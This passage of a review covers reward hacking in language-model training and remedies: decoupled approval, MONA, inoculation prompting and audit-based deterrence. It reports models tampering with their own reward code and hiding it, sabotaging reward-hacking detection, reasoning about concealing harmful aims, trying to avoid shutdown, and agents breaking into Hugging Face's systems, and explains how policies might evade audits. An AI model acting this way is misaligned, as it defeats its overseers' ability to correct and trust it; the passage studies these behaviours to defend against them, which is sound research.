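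None of the proposed mechanisms explains all these results. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends comparing new rewards with random ones and testing them on several model families.

### Feedback on an action not taken

Deliberate decoupling addresses a different problem, which arises when an agent can change the feedback it receives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assistant that is rewarded for its user's satisfaction and could learn to make the user easier to please.

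Their method draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training reinforces the query according to its rating. The rating covers the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating at each step.

Suppose an agent can do its task, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper with the feedback, which the supervisor rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for the task and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, if the agent tampers half the time, a query about the task receives 1 or 11, averaging 6, while a query about tampering receives 0 or 10, averaging 5. The average for the task is 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

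In general, let δ(k) be the honest rating of query k and c the amount that the executed action adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The last factor is zero, as it was for the coin toss. Both results follow because, on average, training reinforces an action only through the part of the signal that correlates with it. A random reward has no such part, so any learning comes from chance and from biases in the training algorithm, such as clipping. (With a constant reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero.) In decoupled approval, the tampering bonus doesn't correlate with the action being reinforced, so on average the model learns only from the supervisor's judgement.

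The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating. If tampering raises the ratings of some queries more than others, for instance by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good, the bonus correlates with the query and the incentive to tamper returns. Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic forms of tampering violate this assumption. Even a uniform bonus makes individual updates noisier. The proof is also for a plain policy gradient, whereas the experiments used PPO, whose clipping could reintroduce some bias.

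They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback passes through objects that it can disturb. A network trained on the true reward played the supervisor, with no ability to recognise tampering. The results for one task are averages over two runs:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
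| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot influence | 6% | 14.8 |

(Q-learning is the method behind DQN, while a policy gradient adjusts the policy directly.)

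The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% rate measures how often an agent disturbed the feedback by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate and lost about 7% of the return. The Q-learning version did worse, and removing a correction for how often it queried each action raised its tampering from 12% to 19%.

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. But that switch both stopped crediting an action with later feedback and supplied advice from a network that already knew how to do the task. In the cleaner comparison, between approval with and without decoupling, decoupling cut tampering by more than half. A human supervisor would be slower and less accurate than the network, and would have to judge queries whose results nobody sees.

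### Approval one step at a time

In those experiments, agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when an opportunity lay on their route, but did not go out of their way to create one. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) in 2025, which applies the same idea to plans with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. That approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later.

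Suppose one possible first step sets up an exploit that will earn 10 points, while an honest first step leads to 6. Ordinary training favours the first. If the overseer rates the preparatory step at 2 and the honest one at 5, MONA favours the honest step, because the 10 points never count towards the preparation. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the exploit, as long as the preparatory step doesn't look especially valuable. But the overseer has to rate steps using foresight, because rating them by the rewards that actually followed would bring back the incentive to prepare an exploit.

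Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models that wrote code to pass their own tests or reviewed loan applications, and on an agent that moved blocks in a grid world. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned multi-step strategies that raised the measured reward at the expense of the intended task, while those trained with MONA did not.

MONA doesn't stop an exploit that takes a single step, since that step still earns its immediate reward. Decoupled approval partly fixes this by separating a step from its own feedback. Both methods lose performance when the overseer judges badly. If the honest plan is so unfamiliar that the overseer rates its first step at 1, an agent trained with MONA learns to avoid that plan too, although an agent in ordinary training could have discovered the plan's value by trying it.

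## Do the learned distortions spread beyond the training task?

Training may reward an exploit in only one kind of task, but it changes a network that the model uses for every task. The exploit might stay in the kind of task where the model learned it, but researchers have reported cases where it spread to other tasks and cases where it brought with it other misbehaviour that no reward had encouraged.

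### A fondness for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless case, in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. A few months later, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

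OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful, nerdy writing. In 76.2% of the datasets the team audited, this reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than outputs for the same problem that didn't.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A change shared across prompts would produce this pattern, because adding the same amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by roughly the same factor whether it starts at 1% or 0.01%.

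Later training can reinforce the habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many of these words. OpenAI therefore had to filter the data as well as remove the reward. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but circumstantial.

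### From a number puzzle to other programs

Exploits can spread in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had learned to exploit the test in their number puzzle and gave them ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset benchmarks. The models could see up to three tests per problem. Another language model judged whether each solution exploited those tests or just contained a bug.

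Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 3% before any puzzle training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final share was between 10% and 14% for all three models.

The models also used different exploits, tampering with the task or its test in the puzzle but writing answers that fitted only the visible tests on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards, not one technique. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. However, the HumanEval problems were still close to the puzzle, since the prompt kept the puzzle's format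 and told the model that it would earn a reward only if the test passed.

### From flattery to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that learn mild exploits go on to more serious ones. They used a series of environments, each with a worse exploit than the last. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later environments rewarded it for flattering a user's work and for altering a checklist so that an unfinished task looked complete. In the final environment, which the team used only for testing, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

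After training on the whole series, the model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to exploit the early environments made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

A rate of 0.14% could still matter if training continued in the final environment. With 16 attempts per group, about one group in 46 would contain tampering. If tampering earned the only reward in its group, GRPO would reinforce it strongly. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would find such an opportunity in practice, because the environments were artificial and made tampering easy.

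### Misbehaviour that earned no reward

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) describes a later, similar test by Anthropic researchers on real training tasks. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code. The researchers told a pretrained model about possible exploits, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

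The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. At the same point in training, its results worsened sharply on every evaluation of broader misbehaviour, although no reward had encouraged that misbehaviour. When the team asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its replies about how to hide harmful aims behind an acceptable answer. When it worked as a coding agent on a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users.

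Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the misbehaviour. Rewarding good behaviour in chat-like conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as did preventing the model from exploiting the tests in the first place.

As another remedy, the team added a line to the training prompt that presented exploiting the tests as acceptable. The model still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

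This result is the most informative about the cause. The broader misbehaviour seems to depend on the model learning to do something that its instructions imply it shouldn't. If exploiting tests were enough to produce it, permission to exploit them should have made no difference.

However, the team had told the model about the exploits beforehand. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) warn in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that priming a model this way may affect how well the results transfer to other environments.

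### Harmless exploits

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues used harmless exploits, which are less recognisably dishonest than cheating on a programming test. They collected about a thousand short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, with replies that scored well on the stated criteria without doing the job properly. They then fine-tuned several models to imitate these replies.

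The models went on to exploit rewards in new settings, and they preferred graders who knew less about the subject. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring, such as giving dangerous advice and trying to avoid a shutdown. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the examples in this dataset were deliberately chosen exploits. The results therefore don't show what a few accidental exploits would do.

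The effect may not require exploits either. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that models associate such data with malicious intent, and that training on it moves them away from their usual role as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. If they are right, exploiting a score is one of many narrow behaviours that can have this effect. Score exploitation deserves special attention because reinforcement learning can produce it without anyone choosing the examples.

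### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was the main driver, and that the models involved were running with reduced safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check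 how they had obtained them. One might expect this interest in the scorer from models that earned reward for exploiting scorers in training. OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations. Huckins's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarises that report as saying that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or verify OpenAI's report, so the link to reward hacking in training is a plausible inference rather than an established finding.

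### Inoculation prompting

The line that MacDiarmid and colleagues added to the training prompt is an example of inoculation prompting. Developers use the training prompt to permit or even request the unwanted behaviour. They remove that instruction after training, and the behaviour should then become rare. Two teams described the method in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

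In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programs that passed the one test in the prompt but failed on other inputs. In some runs, they added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to write code that worked only for that test. When later prompted without the instruction, the models from those runs exploited the visible test less often and wrote correct programs more often than models trained on the same data with ordinary prompts.

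With two of the four instructions the team tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every training example was an exploit. Wichers and colleagues think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. Similar methods reduced sycophancy, harassment and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

Tan and colleagues showed in a toy case that inoculation can be selective. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish, which taught it both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

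They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment by telling the models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants. This greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, the *School of Reward Hacks* examples or the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, probably because the prompt described general malice rather than that behaviour.

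### Why permission might help

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model shows some behaviour 1% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. The log-odds of the behaviour rise from −4.6 to 4.6, an increase of 9.2. If an instruction already produces the behaviour 90% of the time, the log-odds start at 2.2 and need to rise by only 2.4.

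Suppose all of this smaller change carries over to prompts without the instruction. The log-odds on those prompts then rise from −4.6 to −2.2, so the behaviour appears 10% of the time instead of 99%. Real networks may not carry over all of the change, but the calculation shows why a stronger instruction should protect better.

Several results fit this account. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well.

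Tan and colleagues tested the account more directly. They first trained a Qwen model to reply in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice", then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. The Bob prompt inoculated against Spanish about as well as a prompt that explicitly mentioned Spanish, even though the name has no inherent link to the language. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals.

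Other results show that an instruction can work as an inoculation without making the model produce the behaviour before training, and that producing it beforehand is not enough. In the coding experiment with Qwen2-7B, none of the instructions made the untrained model exploit the test, yet they worked as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues explain that this model had not yet learned to follow instructions, which accounts for the lack of exploits but not for the successful inoculation. In the sycophancy experiment, three instructions made the model very sycophantic but still worked poorly as inoculations. Replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct also made it much less effective.

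Another possibility is that the model learns to misbehave only when its prompt calls for it. When Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, two Qwen models exploited the puzzle's test in nearly 100% of attempts with a prompt that described the loophole, but almost never without it. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could change little overall and show most of that change only when given the prompt.

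### What inoculation leaves behind

If the instruction acts as a trigger, other prompts might also set off the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a short prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out broad misalignment in a model they had inoculated, even though the prompt asked for nothing harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt showed misalignment under several other system prompts, including a benign one. A developer who tests only with the standard prompt could therefore overestimate how well inoculation has worked.

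Wichers and colleagues tested six models and found that inoculation also made two of them more likely to behave badly when someone asked them to. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Designers also need to know which behaviour to name, so the method offers little help against an exploit that nobody has anticipated.

Inoculation can also reduce performance. Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model fine-tuned on contaminated puzzle solutions. Inoculation kept exploitation below 20%, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. With penalties for detected tampering, its performance recovered and kept improving.

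A likely reason is that the model got little practice at the puzzle. If all eight attempts in a group use the exploit, every advantage is zero. That limits how strongly training reinforces the exploit, but it also leaves no signal for solving the puzzle honestly. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the instruction does not change the example replies.

Reinforcement learning could avoid it too, by generating replies with the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only when updating the model. Wichers and colleagues describe this version as future work. In experiments published in October 2025, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues used different prompts for generation and training, which reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards. The Wichers and Tan papers both cite these experiments.

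## How likely must detection be, and how large the penalty?

In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, a program could check any reply exactly at almost no cost. For most tasks, a reliable check means paying for a person or a larger model to examine the reply, so designers can afford to check only some outputs. They must choose how many to check and how heavily to penalise the cheating they find. Since the 1960s, economists have studied the same choice in law enforcement, where catching more offenders also costs money.

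### Becker's model of deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers a higher expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Suppose the offence brings in an income of Y, the probability of conviction is p and the fine is f. The expected utility of the offence is then

$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

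where U is the value the person puts on an amount of money. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average amount, Y − pf, so cheating stops paying once the expected penalty pf exceeds the gain. For example, if a passenger saves €3 by travelling without a ticket and has a 5% chance of meeting an inspector, any fine above €60 makes the ticket the better choice.

Only the product of p and f matters to a risk-neutral person. A 1% chance of a €300 fine deters the passenger as well as a 5% chance of a €60 fine, and it needs about a fifth as many inspections. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders combines extremely rare detection with correspondingly high fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit him with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral person is everything that person owns.

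When the average fine is the same, rare large fines deter risk-averse people more than frequent small ones do, and deter risk-seeking people less. Suppose someone with €100 faces an average fine of €10, either as a 50% chance of losing €20 or as a 12.5% chance of losing €80. If their utility is the square root of wealth, which makes them risk-averse, the frequent small fine is as bad as a certain loss of €10.28 and the rare large one is as bad as a certain loss of €13.34. If their utility is the square of wealth, which makes them risk-seeking, the equivalent losses are €9.45 and €6.19.

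Becker used this to interpret the common belief among judges that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. If the judges are right, his model implies that offenders like risk.

### Deterrence without deliberation

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to language models. Under its definition, a policy has an incentive to behave in some way if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Becker did not assume that offenders know everything or calculate at great speed, and this definition requires even less of a policy.

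Suppose a policy cheats with probability π, cheating earns g more than honest work, and an audit with probability p subtracts f from the reward of a cheating reply. In plain policy-gradient training with these two options, the average update changes the log-odds of cheating in proportion to

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(g - pf)$$

Cheating becomes rarer when Becker's condition holds, meaning that pf exceeds g, where p is the probability of detection, f is the fine and g is the gain from cheating. This works even if the policy has no information about audits, because the training updates average over audited and unaudited episodes. The update is linear in the reward, so on average training treats the policy as risk-neutral, and combining a higher audit rate with a smaller fine should make no difference if pf stays the same.

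However, real updates use a limited number of replies. If a batch contains 20 cheating replies and audits check 2% of outputs, there is a 67% chance that the audits miss all 20 and the whole batch reinforces cheating. The other batches contain at least one very large penalty. If audits check 20% of outputs, they miss every cheating reply in only about 1% of batches.

Because the update contains the factor π(1 − π), it is tiny in either direction when cheating is very rare, and a cheat that the policy never tries goes unpunished. The calculation also assumes that the policy cannot tell which replies the audit will check. If it could, it might learn to cheat only on the replies that won't be checked.

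### The solver and the auditor

In Becker's simplest model, an offender faces a fixed risk of detection. Agarwal and colleagues train two models together, a solver that answers prompts and an auditor that decides which answers to check. In their basic game, the solver receives a reward r_A for an honest answer or for a cheating answer that the auditor doesn't check, and a lower reward r_M if an audit catches it cheating. Cheating also earns a bonus Ω, whether or not it is caught. The bonus represents any incentive to cheat that comes from the rest of training, such as a preference for persuasive wrong answers over admissions of uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues assume this incentive exists and do not estimate its size.

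Honesty earns more than cheating by

$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

so audits deter cheating when their rate exceeds Ω/(r_A − r_M). With Ω = 0.3, r_A = 1 and r_M = −0.5, the threshold is 0.3/1.5, or 20%. At exactly that rate, a cheating answer earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.3 = 1, the same as an honest one. At 10% it earns 1.15, and at 30% it earns 0.85. If Ω were above 1.5, even an audit of every answer would not be enough.

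The auditor has payoffs of its own. It earns r_catch for catching a cheating answer, loses r_fp for accusing an honest one and pays r_audit for every audit. If the solver is honest with probability p_honest, each audit brings the auditor an average of

$$r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}} - p_{\text{honest}}\,(r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}})$$

Suppose the solver starts out cheating often and the auditor starts out auditing often. The solver learns to be honest, which makes auditing less and less worthwhile, so the auditor learns to stop. The solver can then cheat freely, which makes audits worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable if Ω is positive but too small to make cheating worthwhile under constant audits, and if auditing lowers the auditor's reward when the solver is honest but raises it when the solver always cheats.

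The only equilibrium is a mixed one, where each model chooses at random and neither could do better by changing its probabilities:

$$p_{\text{honest}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

The solver's honesty depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If the solver were any more honest, the auditor would stop auditing, and if it were any less honest, the auditor would audit everything. Only one level of honesty leaves the auditor willing to do either. By the same reasoning, the audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs. Suppose r_catch is 1, r_fp is 0.5 and r_audit is 0.1:

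| Change to the payoffs | Audit rate in equilibrium | Honest answers in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| Harsher penalty for the solver (r_M = −2) | 10% | 60% |
| Stronger pull towards cheating (Ω = 0.6) | 40% | 60% |
| Larger reward for catching cheats (r_catch = 2) | 20% | 76% |

The harsher penalty doesn't make the solver more honest, because the auditor responds by checking half as often, so the only benefit is fewer audits. To make the solver more honest, designers have to make auditing more rewarding for the auditor.

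This result depends on training the auditor to weigh the cost of its audits. If designers instead audit a random 25% of answers, the audit rate cannot fall, and with the original payoffs training pushes the solver towards complete honesty. Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor because a solver might learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed one.

### Changing the rewards during training

Designers would ideally have an honest solver that needs no audits, but this is an equilibrium only if the solver has no incentive to cheat. In theory, fixed rewards could come close by raising r_catch to 60, which would make the solver honest 99% of the time, and by setting a penalty harsh enough to make audits rare. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that the two policies generally do not converge to the mixed equilibrium, so training might circle around it or drift away. The networks may also be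 unable to represent the required probabilities.

A controller therefore changes the rewards as training proceeds. Because policies adapt gradually, these changes could hold them near honest, unaudited behaviour even though they would not stay there by themselves. The controller selects a set of rewards, lets both models train on it, measures the results on held-out problems and then selects again. It selects by Thompson sampling, which favours sets that have done well but keeps trying those it has seldom tested.

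The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor either writes one test that it expects the program to fail or abstains. The controller had eight sets of rewards to choose from, and it judged them by how the designers valued each outcome:

| Outcome | Value to the designers |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no objection from the auditor | 1.0 |
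| Wrong program that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program that the auditor wrongly rejects | −0.3 |
| Wrong program that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

Agarwal and colleagues say that these values favour abstaining over a wrong attempt. But if the auditor catches more than 73% of wrong programs, a wrong attempt is worth more on average than abstaining.

A hallucination here is a wrong program submitted by the solver. On held-out problems, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with adaptive rewards. It ended at 59.8% when both models trained on a fixed reward table of the same kind, 60.8% with a fixed reward for correctness alone, and 62.2% when the solver trained without an auditor. The final rate with adaptive rewards was 52% lower than the best of these three baselines. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%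 with adaptive rewards, 32% lower than the 84% with the fixed correctness reward.

On LiveCodeBench, the reduction came entirely from answering less often. The adaptive solver got fewer problems right than the one trained on the fixed correctness reward, and it submitted wrong programs for 27 percentage points fewer problems. It must therefore have abstained, or failed to finish, on a share of problems at least 27 points larger. The programs it did submit were more likely to be correct, but it gave up so many chances of a correct answer that it scored below the untrained model by the designers' own values. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the change of benchmark, since the solver had learned when to abstain by training on problems of a different difficulty.

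The experiment is also an imperfect test of the theory. In the basic game, a cheat that escapes the audit earns the same reward as an honest answer. The experiment's reward tables, however, could give a different value to a wrong program that the auditor missed, because the team ran every program against known tests. The controller also used results on held-out problems, which the fixed baselines did not. The gains could come from this extra information as much as from better deterrence. Each method had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

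Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a positive reward for abstaining. It learned to abstain on nearly everything. In their main comparison, the solver trained alone got no positive reward for abstaining and kept guessing. Testing several intermediate rewards for abstaining would better show whether the auditor was necessary.

### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

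Wang, Du and colleagues tested Becker's trade-off directly, in additional runs of the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model. Each reply had a fixed chance p of an audit by the gold reward, their stand-in for true quality. An unaudited reply earned its proxy score z_p. An audited one earned

$$R = z_g - F\,\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

where z_g is its gold score. The audit therefore replaces the proxy score with the gold score and also fines the reply F points for every unit by which the proxy overrated it beyond a tolerance τ. About 90% of replies written before reinforcement learning fell within this tolerance.

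They compared three settings, pairing audit rates (p) of 2%, 5% and 20% with penalties (F) of 50, 20 and 5, so p × F was always 1. Durlauf and Nagin likewise hold constant the product of the probability of capture and sentence length in their analysis of prison sentences.

If deterrence depends only on the expected fine, all three rates should work equally well. The gold reward was no longer a neutral measure of the outcome, because the audits had made it part of the training signal. The team therefore had two Gemma 4 models compare the trained policy's replies to 300 prompts with its replies from before reinforcement learning.

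| Treatment | Replies audited | F | Win rate | Unbacked share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Gold score for every reply | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −26% |
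| Length penalty | 0% | – | 0.604 | 60% |
| Lower of two proxy scores | 0% | – | 0.614 | 22% |

(A negative share means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score.)

Across the three audit rates, the win rate rose by 0.039 for every tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare severe audits barely beat no audits, although they halved the unbacked share. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that certainty deters better than severity. Nearly all of the improvement came between 2% and 5%, so the evidence that 2% was too rare is stronger than the evidence that 20% was better than 5%.

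### Why rare severe audits did poorly

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noisy updates. For a reply one unit beyond the tolerance, the average fine is 1 point at every audit rate, but its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 7 points at an audit rate of 2%, 4.4 at 5% and 2 at 20%. Each training step used 512 replies. At a rate of 2%, about ten of them received an audit, and early in training perhaps one of those exceeded the tolerance. That single reply could then dominate the update. The lowest advantage that the team recorded was −28.7 with audits of 2%, −7.5 with audits of 20% and −1.3 without audits.

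The training method spreads this noise to other replies. It compares each reply with the average of the other seven to the same prompt, so a fine of 50 points on one reply raises the advantage of each of the others by about 7 points. If another of the seven exploited the reward model and escaped the audit, training strongly reinforces it. These errors cancel over enough updates, but 600 steps may not be enough when fines are rare. (The method does not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, and that division would limit the effect of a large fine.)

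Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the three treatments also differ in average reward. Suppose a reply has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of 1, and the tolerance is 1. If audited, it gets 1 − 50 = −49 points under the rare severe rule and 1 − 5 = −4 under the frequent mild one. Its average reward is 1.96 under the rare severe rule and 1.60 under the frequent mild one. The expected fine is the same, but frequent audits replace the proxy score with the lower gold score more often, which reduces the average reward.

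To separate the effect of fines from the effect of better scores, Wang, Du and colleagues ran audits at a 5% rate that replaced the proxy score with the gold score but imposed no fine. The win rate was 0.680, which was 0.014 higher than with no audits. When the audits also carried fines, the improvement was 0.043. They infer that deterrence caused most of the effect. This is reasonable at 5%, but at 20% the gold score replaces the proxy score four times as often, and they did not test that rate without fines. Using the gold score for every reply, with no fines, gave a win rate of 0.757, so better information could explain much of the result at 20%.

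Larger expected fines also worked better in short pilot runs. Expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of the gap in unbacked reward between no audits and full use of the gold score. The team chose 1, the largest value in the pilots, so a larger expected fine might have worked better still or might have made the noise worse.

### What an audit buys

Even when the expected fine is held constant, auditing 20% of replies takes ten times as many gold scores as auditing 2%. Over a full run of about 307,000 replies, each thousand audits raised the win rate by about 0.001 at the 2% rate, 0.0028 at 5% and 0.0008 at 20%. If each audit is expensive, the 5% rate was the best value of the three.

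In the targeted runs, the team audited a reply whenever the Qwen reward model scored it far above a reward model from the Llama family. They set the threshold for this gap to select 5% of the replies written before reinforcement learning. As the policy changed, the two models' scores diverged more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. The workload of targeted auditing is therefore harder to predict than that of random auditing, because it depends on what the policy learns.

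Wang, Du and colleagues report that targeted and random audits were about equally efficient, raising the win rate by 0.0026 and 0.0028 per thousand audits, respectively. But this compares targeted audits at a rate of 8.2% with random audits at 5%, and increasing random audits beyond 5% brought little further benefit. Interpolating between the random results at 5% and 20% on a logarithmic scale suggests that random audits at 8.2% would have produced a win rate of about 0.711, compared with 0.731 for targeted audits. Targeting may therefore have been somewhat better for the same number of audits, though with three runs per treatment the difference could be chance.

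A policy that can anticipate a rule also has an incentive to evade it, much as taxpayers report incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. In the targeted runs, 3.7% more replies than expected had disagreement scores just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% in a random-audit run. The 95% interval for the difference, from −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero. Any evasion was too small to reduce the number of audits.

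Two remedies that require fewer resources than audits produced worse replies than training without audits. The length penalty cut the average reply from 424 tokens to 152. The same penalty had kept replies close to their original length in a 150-step pilot, but it became too strong later in training. Rewarding the lower of two reward models' scores roughly halved the unbacked share, as the rare severe audits did, but it lengthened replies to 728 tokens and lowered the win rate. A smaller gap between proxy and gold scores does not by itself mean that readers would prefer the replies.

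### Certainty and severity for people

The finding that rare, severe penalties work poorly resembles a common conclusion about crime, but the reasons economists and criminologists give for that conclusion mostly do not apply to a policy in training.

In economic theory, severe fines can still deter when they are rare. According to Polinsky and Shavell's entry *law, public enforcement of* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), if people dislike risk, authorities can make fines rarer and larger without losing deterrence, even though the average fine falls. In the earlier example, a 12.5% chance of losing about €67 is as bad for the cautious person as a 50% chance of losing €20, although the average fine drops from €10 to €8.33. However, people then bear more risk, and the harm this does them may outweigh the savings on enforcement. By contrast, the severe audits of 2% failed to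 deter, at least as measured by the quality of the replies.

The evidence on crime gives more direct support for certainty. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews this research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He discusses several studies of harsher punishment:

| Change in punishment | Effect |
|---|---|
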